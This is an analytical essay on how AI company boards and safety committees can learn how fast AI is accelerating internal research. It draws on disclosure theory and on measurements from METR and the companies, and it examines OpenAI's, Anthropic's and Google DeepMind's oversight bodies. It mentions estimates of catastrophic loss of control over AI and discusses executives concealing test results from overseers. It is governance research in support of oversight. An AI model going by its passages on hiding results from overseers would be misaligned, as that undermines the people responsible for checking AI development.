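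Some European countries divide the work between a management board, which advises the chief executive, and a supervisory board, which monitors him. In the model, the chief executive tells his advisers everything, but tells the supervisors only if he cares very little about control. Otherwise the supervisors can act only on what they find out themselves. A safety committee that checks the chief executive's work but never helps him with it would be in much the same position.

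In a 2003 draft by Adams and Ferreira, the chief executive withholds information because the board uses what he tells it to judge his ability, and he fears dismissal. That fear matters less for acceleration, which most directors would regard as a success, so the later version, in which he fears interference, fits an AI company better.

### The chief executive as the only link

In *Structural Holes, CEOs, and Informational Monopolies* (2005), law professor Lawrence Mitchell draws on sociology to argue that independent boards strengthen the chief executive, because he becomes the only link between the directors and the rest of the company.

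The sociologist Ronald Burt calls a gap between two groups whose members don't know each other a structural hole. Whoever bridges the gap can control what each group learns about the other. Mitchell imagines a university president whose physicists ask for childcare. The president threatens to take the money from the law school, the law school objects, and the president cites that objection when refusing the physicists. The trick works only while the physicists and lawyers don't talk to each other.

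Mitchell cites figures by Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black showing that in 1970 company insiders held an average of 54% of the board seats in their sample and independent directors held 20%. By 1991 the median large company had 23% insiders and 64% independents. The insiders, and the bankers and lawyers who worked regularly with the company, had known managers below the chief executive. When these directors left, the board lost those contacts.

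Mitchell argues that inside directors, who depend on the chief executive for their jobs, don't need to oppose him openly. They can privately tell an independent director what is going on, and the independent director can lead the challenge. Sutskever did something like this with his memo to OpenAI's outside directors, but he waited a long time first, so having an insider on the board does not guarantee that the information arrives promptly.

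Mitchell allows for several exceptions. Auditors can give directors financial information, though they work closely with management. Some managers have their own ties to directors, and some directors are forceful enough to insist on checking what they hear. He also admits that a wholly independent board is an idealisation and that he has not tested his theory. His claim that it would be irrational for a chief executive to let subordinates meet the directors seems too strong, because a chief executive who kept them all away would soon seem to be hiding something.

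The same information gap can exist between a chief executive and his staff. Mitchell suggests that Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, may have deliberately avoided learning what his chief financial officer was doing so that he could deny knowing about it. This is speculation about Skilling, but the tactic would work well for research speed, because a chief executive who never asks the head of research for a figure can honestly tell the board that he doesn't have one.

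Mitchell would disagree with Adams and Ferreira about what to change. For Mitchell, giving the head of research a board seat would help because it adds a second link between the board and the company. In Adams and Ferreira's model, insiders bring no information of their own, so adding one helps only by making the board less threatening.

Both arguments weaken when directors have expertise or sources of their own. Adams and Ferreira's model assumes that directors don't know where to look until the chief executive tells them. A director who has run AI research might well know which tests to ask about, and would also give better advice, so the chief executive would have more reason to talk. Mitchell's argument rests on directors depending on a single link, but a director who hears regularly from several researchers does not. Such sources also make silence risky for the chief executive, because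 directors may discover what he withheld. Adams and Ferreira include no penalty for being found out, but they do conclude that greater independence will not improve oversight unless boards also get better access to information.

### Studies of outside directors

Comparing companies that have many outside directors with companies that have few shows little about the directors' effect, because a company may add outsiders in response to trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, largely avoided this problem by studying companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where information about the company was easy to get and worsened where it was hard to get.

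An outsider would find it hard to learn how fast an AI company's research is going, so the study is a warning against simply adding more outsiders to its board. It is weaker evidence that executives withhold information, because outside directors could do harm at a complicated company even if the chief executive told them everything he had told the insiders. Duchin and colleagues mention in a working version of the paper that poorly informed directors may push a company down unprofitable paths.

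James Westphal's *Board Games* (1998) deals more directly with the behaviour of chief executives. According to Mitchell, Westphal found that chief executives with more independent boards used more ingratiation and persuasion, which counteracted the board's greater potential control. Mitchell considers this close to manipulation. But a chief executive could flatter directors without hiding test results from them, and vice versa.

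A year later Westphal found that chief executives with social ties to their directors sought more advice, and that their companies performed better. This fits the idea that executives consult a board more when it is friendlier. Mitchell also cites April Klein's finding that companies with insiders on their finance and investment committees did better, perhaps because the insiders brought useful information.

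These findings are all roughly consistent with Adams and Ferreira and with Mitchell. But none of the findings measures what executives left out of board papers, and Adams and Ferreira concede that how much managers share with their boards would be difficult to test. The claim that tougher boards get less information from management is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### What silence reveals when the board knows that evidence exists

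Directors can sometimes learn from what an executive does not tell them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows how, using the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside. He may withhold the number but may not lie about it. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number.

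Economists call this argument unravelling. The seller with the fullest box says how full it is so that buyers won't assume it is average. That lowers the average among the sellers who stay silent, so the seller with the next-fullest box discloses too, and so on down to the emptiest box.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He also pointed out that the argument depends on a strong assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify a seller's claim to have reported everything he knows.

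A high measurement of acceleration is bad news to a board that worries about it. If the directors know that the chief executive has a reliable measurement and he doesn't show it to them, they should assume the highest value they consider possible. An executive who expects them to reason this way will show them the measurement, whatever it is.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence, like a director with ten minutes for an agenda item. The seller shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst piece shown. A director whose board paper contains three reassuring tests out of twenty should therefore assume that the other seventeen are no more reassuring than the least reassuring of the three, but she can do this only if she knows that twenty were run.

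### When the evidence may not exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their company's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors may not know whether a manager has any information. As Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one who has no news, so unravelling stops partway.

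Suppose a board does not know how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It considers every value equally likely on a scale from 0 (no acceleration) to 1 (the most anyone considers possible). The chief executive has a reliable measurement with probability q. The directors know q, but not whether he has a measurement. He wants their estimate to be as low as possible. If he has a measurement, he can show it to them or keep quiet, but he cannot change it.

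He will show any value that is lower than what the directors would assume from his silence, and hide any value that is higher. Call the dividing line t. If he is silent, he may have no measurement, in which case acceleration averages 0.5. Or he may be hiding a value between t and 1, and such values average (1 + t)/2. The directors' estimate is the average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each explanation is:

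[(1 − q) × 1/2 + q(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] / (1 − qt)

At the dividing line he must be indifferent between showing and hiding, so this estimate has to equal t. That gives qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and therefore

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

| Chance that he has a measurement (q) | He hides values above (t) | Chance that he is hiding one | Chance that the board sees none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.59 | 21% | 71% |
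| 75% | 0.67 | 25% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.83 | 16% | 20% |
| 100% | hides nothing | 0% | 0% |

When q is 75%, he hides the top third of the range. When it is 96%, he hides the top sixth, and when it is 100%, he hides nothing. He is equally self-interested in every row. A rule that forces the company to measure acceleration therefore reduces concealment even if it doesn't make him less self-interested, as long as the directors know about the rule.

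Partial measurement helps much less than it seems to. The chance that the executive is hiding a measurement rises until q reaches 75%, because he has more measurements to hide, and then falls. The most alarming results are also the last to be disclosed as q rises, and the board would not see an acceleration of 0.9 until q passed about 98.8%. A company that measured nearly all its models but made exceptions for urgent projects could leave its directors unaware of the cases they most need to know about.

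The directors can still infer something from silence. When q, the probability that the executive has a measurement, is 75%, they should raise their estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. But they can't tell whether he has no measurement, as in half of such silences, or is hiding a value, which averages 0.83.

A chief executive might prefer not to measure at all. If the directors would step in once their estimate passed 0.6, he could avoid this by never measuring, because their estimate would stay at 0.5. If they know that he measures three times out of four, his silence raises their estimate to about two-thirds and they step in. This is a good reason not to let him decide whether to measure.

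Even if the directors are certain that the chief executive has measured a capability, he may withhold the result if reporting it has a drawback for him. Smith's notes include a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost. In the example, if reporting is as unwelcome to him as a rise of 0.1 in the board's estimate, he hides any result in the top fifth of the range, although the directors know he has the figure. Reporting might risk a leak to a competitor, or create a written record that a plaintiff could use later. In this case the directors don't have to infer the result, because a majority of them can order him to hand over a measurement they know about.

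### Lies, trust and honest executives

The most important thing the example leaves out is lying. Grossman justified leaving it out by considering only statements that somebody can easily check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. His contrasting example was a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. The invented board paper's "strong gains on research tasks" is closer to the doctor's claim than to the diamond's weight.

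Compulsory measurement ensures that the company has the true figure, but the board may not learn it if a chief executive who has measured 0.9 can safely report 0.3. The example assumes that executives don't make misstatements like the one Altman reportedly made about the Deployment Safety Board's approvals. Wells Fargo's figure of 230 dismissals raises a different problem, because it was an accurate count of the wrong group. Someone other than the executive must be able to check both the number and what it covers.

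Badawi, in *Lobbying, Pandering, and Information in the Firm*, discusses distortion that persists even when everybody expects it. Investors assume that managers slightly inflate reported earnings, so managers who report accurately look worse than they are. Similarly, if directors add a third to every acceleration figure they receive, an executive who wants to look cautious has a reason to understate the figures. Badawi also describes pandering, in which subordinates recommend projects they know to be inferior because of how they expect the person in charge to decide.

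The calculation also assumes that directors suspect a hidden result when management is silent. Sharpe's directors, who tend to trust a person in authority, might take silence to mean that there is nothing to report. Their estimate would then stay at 0.5, and the chief executive could hide everything above 0.5 however often the company measured. Compulsory measurement would achieve little at such a company unless somebody taught the directors to ask for the result.

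Real executives are sometimes more forthcoming than the one in the example. Smith cites research that found that models of this kind cannot explain how often managers voluntarily forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for being open, or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent. A chief executive who expects to face the same directors for years has similar reasons to tell them about acceleration early, especially if they could find out another way.

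### Why an AI executive might hide acceleration or advertise it

AI executives have strong reasons not to tell the board about acceleration. Directors who learn about it may want to limit how researchers use the company's models, and an executive who believes competitors won't accept the same limit could sincerely think this would be disastrous. Secrecy also has commercial value, as OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux suggested about the Astra model, and each additional person who knows about such a model could leak it.

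A formal threshold for acceleration, such as Anthropic's, also gives executives a reason to prefer a measurement just below it. And executives may tell themselves that they are protecting the directors from legally awkward knowledge.

The same executives also have reasons to advertise acceleration, since doing so helps them raise money, recruit researchers and persuade the board to pay for more chips. OpenAI publicly announced its automated research intern, which suggests that it doesn't only want to keep quiet. An executive who wants a high estimate does the reverse of the one in the example. If he has a measurement 75% of the time, he shows values in the top two-thirds of the range and hides those in the bottom third.

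In the same week, an executive can want the safety committee to believe a low figure and the directors who approve the budget to believe a high one. A director can look for the discrepancy by comparing the two presentations, or by comparing either one with what the company tells investors.

But if the directors don't know which motive is stronger, they can infer much less from silence. Suppose they think the chief executive is equally likely to want a high or a low estimate, and they know for certain that he has a measurement. His silence could mean that he is hiding a high value or a low one, so their estimate stays at 0.5. He can then hide everything above 0.5 if he wants a low estimate, and everything below it if he wants a high one. Knowing that he has a measurement therefore no longer ensures that the directors will learn the result, and the board has to order him to report every result,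 high or low.

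## What a board would need to know about internal acceleration

A board that orders executives to report every result on internal acceleration still has to say which results it means. A company can measure what its models can do, how much its researchers use them, or how much they speed up research. The board most needs to know the speedup, but that is the hardest to measure, so executives will usually have better figures for the other two.

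### What the models can do

A board would learn most from asking for a test of each unreleased model on research tasks that skilled people have also attempted. METR uses such tests to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

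The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make a time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that large, the true figure behind the 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. A director therefore learns more by comparing two successive models on the same tasks than from either model's time horizon alone.

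A model's time horizon does not measure how much the model speeds up research. People have to choose its tasks, and they have to check its work because a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length. If researchers mostly give it two-hour jobs, a longer horizon may save them little time until they change how they work.

Most of these tests also use tasks with answers that a computer can check, which probably makes the models look more capable than they are. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, including designing new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up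 as much.

The board should also ask how far the best internal model is ahead of the best released one, and when staff began using it. Including Anthropic's internal models as well as its public ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. It also defeats an argument that Mowshowitz says could be made from the public models alone, that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate.

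The gap can also mislead. It widens when a company holds a model back for safety work and narrows when it hurries a release, even if the pace of research has not changed. The size of the gap also depends on the test. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August an internal model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead on an index that combines many benchmarks, but showed a big jump on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic had not given it the broad skills that the index rewards. A director who saw only the index would have missed the improvement that matters most for acceleration.

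### How much researchers use them

In January 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Spending is easy to count, but it doesn't measure research progress, because six agents working all night on a bad idea cost as much as six working on a good one.

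The share of research chips that agents use has the same weakness, and figures for a single model can mislead further. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. A board that saw only the Astra figure would have thought that this research had slowed sharply, when most of it had moved to other models.

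Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the amount of code per engineer had risen about eightfold. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined what that implies for research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now produce a lot of code they would previously have skipped, much of it presumably worth less.

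The number of experiments per researcher is a closer measure of research. OpenAI's figure reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its supply of chips had also grown significantly. The additional experiments may also be less valuable. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). They probably skipped the least promising ones.

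The best usage figure may be how often people have to intervene in agents' work. Over the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. A steady fall in that share would suggest agents were taking over more of the work, although it could also mean that researchers had stopped checking.

### How much faster research goes

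Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work may mislead a board, because people judge their own speed badly. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the misjudgement is still relevant. A head of research who asks the staff and honestly passes on their answers could give the board a figure that is wrong even about the direction of the effect.

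METR (2026) followed up on the trial, but some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so the experiment probably left out work where AI helped most. METR has also tried to estimate time savings from coding agents' transcripts, which does not require anyone to work without AI.

Anthropic's staff surveys have met similar criticism. Employees reported that the Mythos model made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the real figure was closer to 1.55 and wanted to know what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it gave little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had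 counted one missing answer as a "no".

A company can measure how quickly its models improve instead of relying on surveys. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and about 15 interviews. Most of the team estimated that models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

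The benchmark evidence is less exact than a single figure suggests. Brinsa reports a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give values from 1.1 to 2.9. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

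METR then ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the speed-up and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. Readers cannot properly check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

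According to *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Google DeepMind's safety framework also treats automated AI research as a capability to track. But a framework is a plan for what to track, so a director would still have to ask for the measurements.

### Two true reports

Suppose AI makes half of a company's research work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 55, with 5 days for the faster half and 50 for the rest, so the whole project is about 1.8 times faster. An executive can truthfully give the board either figure, so a director who hears "ten" should ask what share of the work it covers.

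She should also ask about the part that hasn't sped up, because it now takes 50 of the 55 days. Doubling the speed of the fast half again would only cut the project to 52.5 days, while doubling the speed of the slow half would cut it to 30 days and raise the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 3.3 times. Overall speed can therefore barely change during several quarters of large gains in the fast half, then rise sharply after a modest improvement in the slow half.

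Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working if the overall pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so their rate of improvement must have more than doubled, perhaps rising two- to threefold. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments, though people can partly make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten because good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

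Under these rough assumptions, two very different figures for Anthropic could both be right. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR's figure for the speed-up in the company's progress was two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a third figure, 1.7, for the part of the acceleration due to AI. An executive could report any of the three to the board as the "AI speed-up".

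A single well-designed test can produce two different reports that are both true. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. The model directs a separate coding agent, which runs the experiments on one chip for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each task.

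The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, though the uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

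Between two quarterly meetings, the models would double on one measure and improve by about 15% on the other. Efficiency matters more at a company that is short of chips, and a board should see both measures. TasteVal's tasks are easy to check and give quick feedback, unlike much frontier research.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

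The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic's formal threshold for dramatic acceleration is also roughly two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

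### Figures go out of date

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in the three months between quarterly meetings (2 to the power of 3/3.6). If the board paper was a month old when the directors read it, its figures are four months old by the next meeting, and a 27-hour horizon would have grown about 2.2-fold, to about 58 hours. New models raise the horizon in jumps, so the real change over any one quarter could be much smaller or larger.

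A month's delay is realistic. Anthropic's report of 14 August covered the models it had in mid-July.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, thinks the delay could become far more serious. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that AI might fully automate AI research within several months or several years, and that the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine years or so. A board that meets quarterly would meet only twice in those six months. His forecast is very uncertain, but a board can prepare for it with little effort by requiring executives to report certain results within days, such as a new model that solves twice as many research tasks as the last one.

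### Concealed, unmeasured and ambiguous acceleration

A board may fail to hear about acceleration because executives conceal it, because nobody has measured it, or because the measurements are ambiguous.

Executives conceal acceleration when they have good evidence of it and keep that evidence from the board. Directors have some chance of detecting this because other people have seen the evidence. They can draw conclusions from an executive's silence if they know that the company measures acceleration, but to learn the result they need a source that the executives do not control.

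The easiest problem for a board to detect is that the company has not measured acceleration. A director only has to ask when and how the company last compared its pace of research with an earlier period. If it never has, management can say so without admitting wrongdoing. The board can then order a measurement, but it may be too late to find out how fast research used to go. Companies should therefore keep a fixed set of research tasks and record how long people take to do them without AI, while staff still know how to work that way.

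METR found ambiguous acceleration at Anthropic. After 11 weeks with far more data than most directors will ever see, the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A director can recognise the ambiguity by asking for the whole range and for the views of anyone who disagrees, but she cannot resolve it. The board should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the range includes its threshold. Otherwise, directors and executives will probably argue about which estimate is best, a subject the executives know more about.

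These cases can overlap. An executive with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 who reports only the 1.1 is concealing the higher estimates, even though 1.1 is a legitimate estimate. One who tells the board it is "too early to say" is treating ambiguous evidence as if there were none.

### A one-page report

A director could ask for the same page every quarter, with the same tasks and definitions. The example below uses made-up figures for the invented company whose new model solved six out of ten research problems. It puts the overall pace first and gives last quarter's figure beside each new one, so that a vague phrase such as "strong gains" cannot replace a number. The row on missing measurements matters as much as the rest, because a company is most likely to skip tests on urgent projects, where acceleration may be greatest.

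**Internal acceleration: figures as of 20 November, for the board meeting of 4 December**

| Question | This quarter | Last quarter | How the figure could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How fast are our models improving, compared with 2024? | 1.6 times (range 1.2 to 2.4) | 1.3 times (range 1.0 to 1.9) | Covers only tasks with checkable answers |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | About 70%; two of our five analysts say under half | About half | A judgement, not a measurement |
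| How many of our ten research problems does the best internal model solve? | 6 | 1 | Ten problems are few; a second run gave 5 |
| How many does the best released model solve? | 1 | 1 | Staff have had the internal model for nine weeks |
| What share of research chips do AI agents use? | 34% | 21% | Includes failed and abandoned work |
| How many experiments does each researcher run a week? | 5.1 | 3.8 | Chips per researcher rose by 20%, which may explain over half of the increase |
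| How many of the agents' successful long tasks needed human help? | 48% | 63% | Researchers may be checking less |
| Which step now slows research most? | Waiting for chips for large training runs | Writing and fixing code | Differs between teams |
| What have we not measured? | Two urgent projects and the data team | The data team | These may be our fastest projects |
| What has changed since these figures? | A newer model finished training on 27 November; no tests yet | Nothing | The 6 out of 10 may already be too low |
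| Have we crossed a threshold that the board set? | Possibly: the range includes our threshold of 2 | No | The answer depends on which analysis we use |

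## Safety committees and trusts at AI companies

A one-page report on internal acceleration is useful only if somebody outside management can demand it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a special safety body that might do so. A company can easily give such a body the power to make decisions without the means to get information, or the reverse. A committee that can stop any release cannot act on a model that nobody has told it about. Executives who see every test result may have all the information they need but not want to act on it.

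OpenAI's arrangement is the best documented, because two state attorneys general insisted on written terms.

### What OpenAI's committee may decide

OpenAI's board announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

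A year later, OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its reorganisation. Attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises nearly identical ones.

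Under these terms, the SSC can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security.

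The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and others who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. But nobody has made public which models were delayed or why.

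The committee's control over a model used only inside OpenAI is less certain. The memorandum gives it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment". Development includes training and testing models that never go on sale, and giving a model to the company's researchers is a kind of deployment. But the only measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, and the committee's publicly known work at that time concerned releases.

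The September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers and the contract behind the approval right could probably settle the question. OpenAI has published neither, although it had to give the contract to California's attorney general. The broad reading seems more natural, since the word "development" would otherwise add little.

OpenAI's safety rules also apply inside the company. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks the most dangerous capabilities, including AI research, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. These rules mostly cover models deployed outside the company. Breaking them can bring penalties in California, so Not For Private Gain doubts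 OpenAI's commitment to anything that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, says that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices, and that the *Preparedness Framework* also covers cases where OpenAI goes further than the law requires.

### What the committee is entitled to know

As an observer at the company's board and committee meetings, Kolter receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and anything else it sends them about safety and security. Executives therefore can't easily brief the company's board without his knowing, but his observer role doesn't give him information they haven't shared with the board. The committee can also require reports from OpenAI's leadership.

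The most promising term, though less well known, requires the company to give the Foundation free access to its research, models and employees, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. As written, this goes well beyond a director's inspection right. The committee could ask to try an unreleased model, or borrow two researchers for a week to see how many of ten research problems the model solves.

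However, this right belongs to the Foundation, so a dispute would go to its whole board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board. The detailed agreement is also unpublished, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever asked for such access.

Most of what the committee hears probably comes from executives. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. A worrying test result therefore passes through two groups of managers before it reaches a director. Employees can also write to the committee directly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did so in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI had dismissed them.

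The attorneys general are even further from the research. The company's senior managers have to be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee only twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require any meetings with the SSC. According to the memorandum, the attorney general relied solely on what OpenAI had told him, so he depends on management for information much as the directors do.

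### Part-time directors

When Kolter became chair in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026. While at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped develop a standard way of training language models from people's judgements.

Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining the committee was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

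In Sharpe's terms, Christiano should help most with assimilation, because he can tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive also has more reason to talk to this kind of expert.

His appointment also met the attorneys general's condition that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still on the committee, three of its five members sat on the company's board.

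The overlap between the two boards probably helps the committee get information, since members who sit on both can inspect the company's records in their own right, but it makes independent decisions harder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives its directors a reason to prefer speed, though they are legally required to ignore such reasons when they decide on safety. The company's own compliance officer also helps provide the annual training that members of both boards must take on their duties.

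The same statement said it was "unrealistic" to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and called for full-time staff and consulting experts. Five directors who each spent 300 hours a year solely on committee work would provide 1,500 hours, less than the roughly 1,800 that one full-time employee works.

By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to give away money, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

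OpenAI has not answered this criticism in any detail. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". This division of roles is a fair reason not to duplicate the company's research, but it does not explain who checks the company's work for the committee. KPBS (2025) reports that OpenAI also did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

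The committee can borrow the company's experts, who know its systems far better than a new Foundation employee would, but these researchers later go back to the managers whose work they have been checking. The outside evaluators listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* might fill part of the gap if they report to the committee. Still, the critics seem to be right that the committee needs its own staff. The Foundation could easily afford a few permanent employees for it, since its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026.

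### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct authority. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Under the terms Anthropic announced in September 2023, they would eventually elect a majority. The trustees cannot halt a release, but if they think the directors are ignoring an acceleration in research, they can choose different ones when seats come up. That could take much longer than a few rounds of faster research. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

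Under the 2023 terms, the trustees were entitled to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. A gradual speed-up in research probably isn't such an action.

Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, came closer to entitling the trustees to the information they would need. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy decided whether a model's capabilities called for stronger safeguards. Before going ahead with a model, they had to send their decision and the report behind it to the board and the trust. The trustees would therefore see the evidence only after the executives had decided, and in a report that management had prepared. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to the trustees' present rights.

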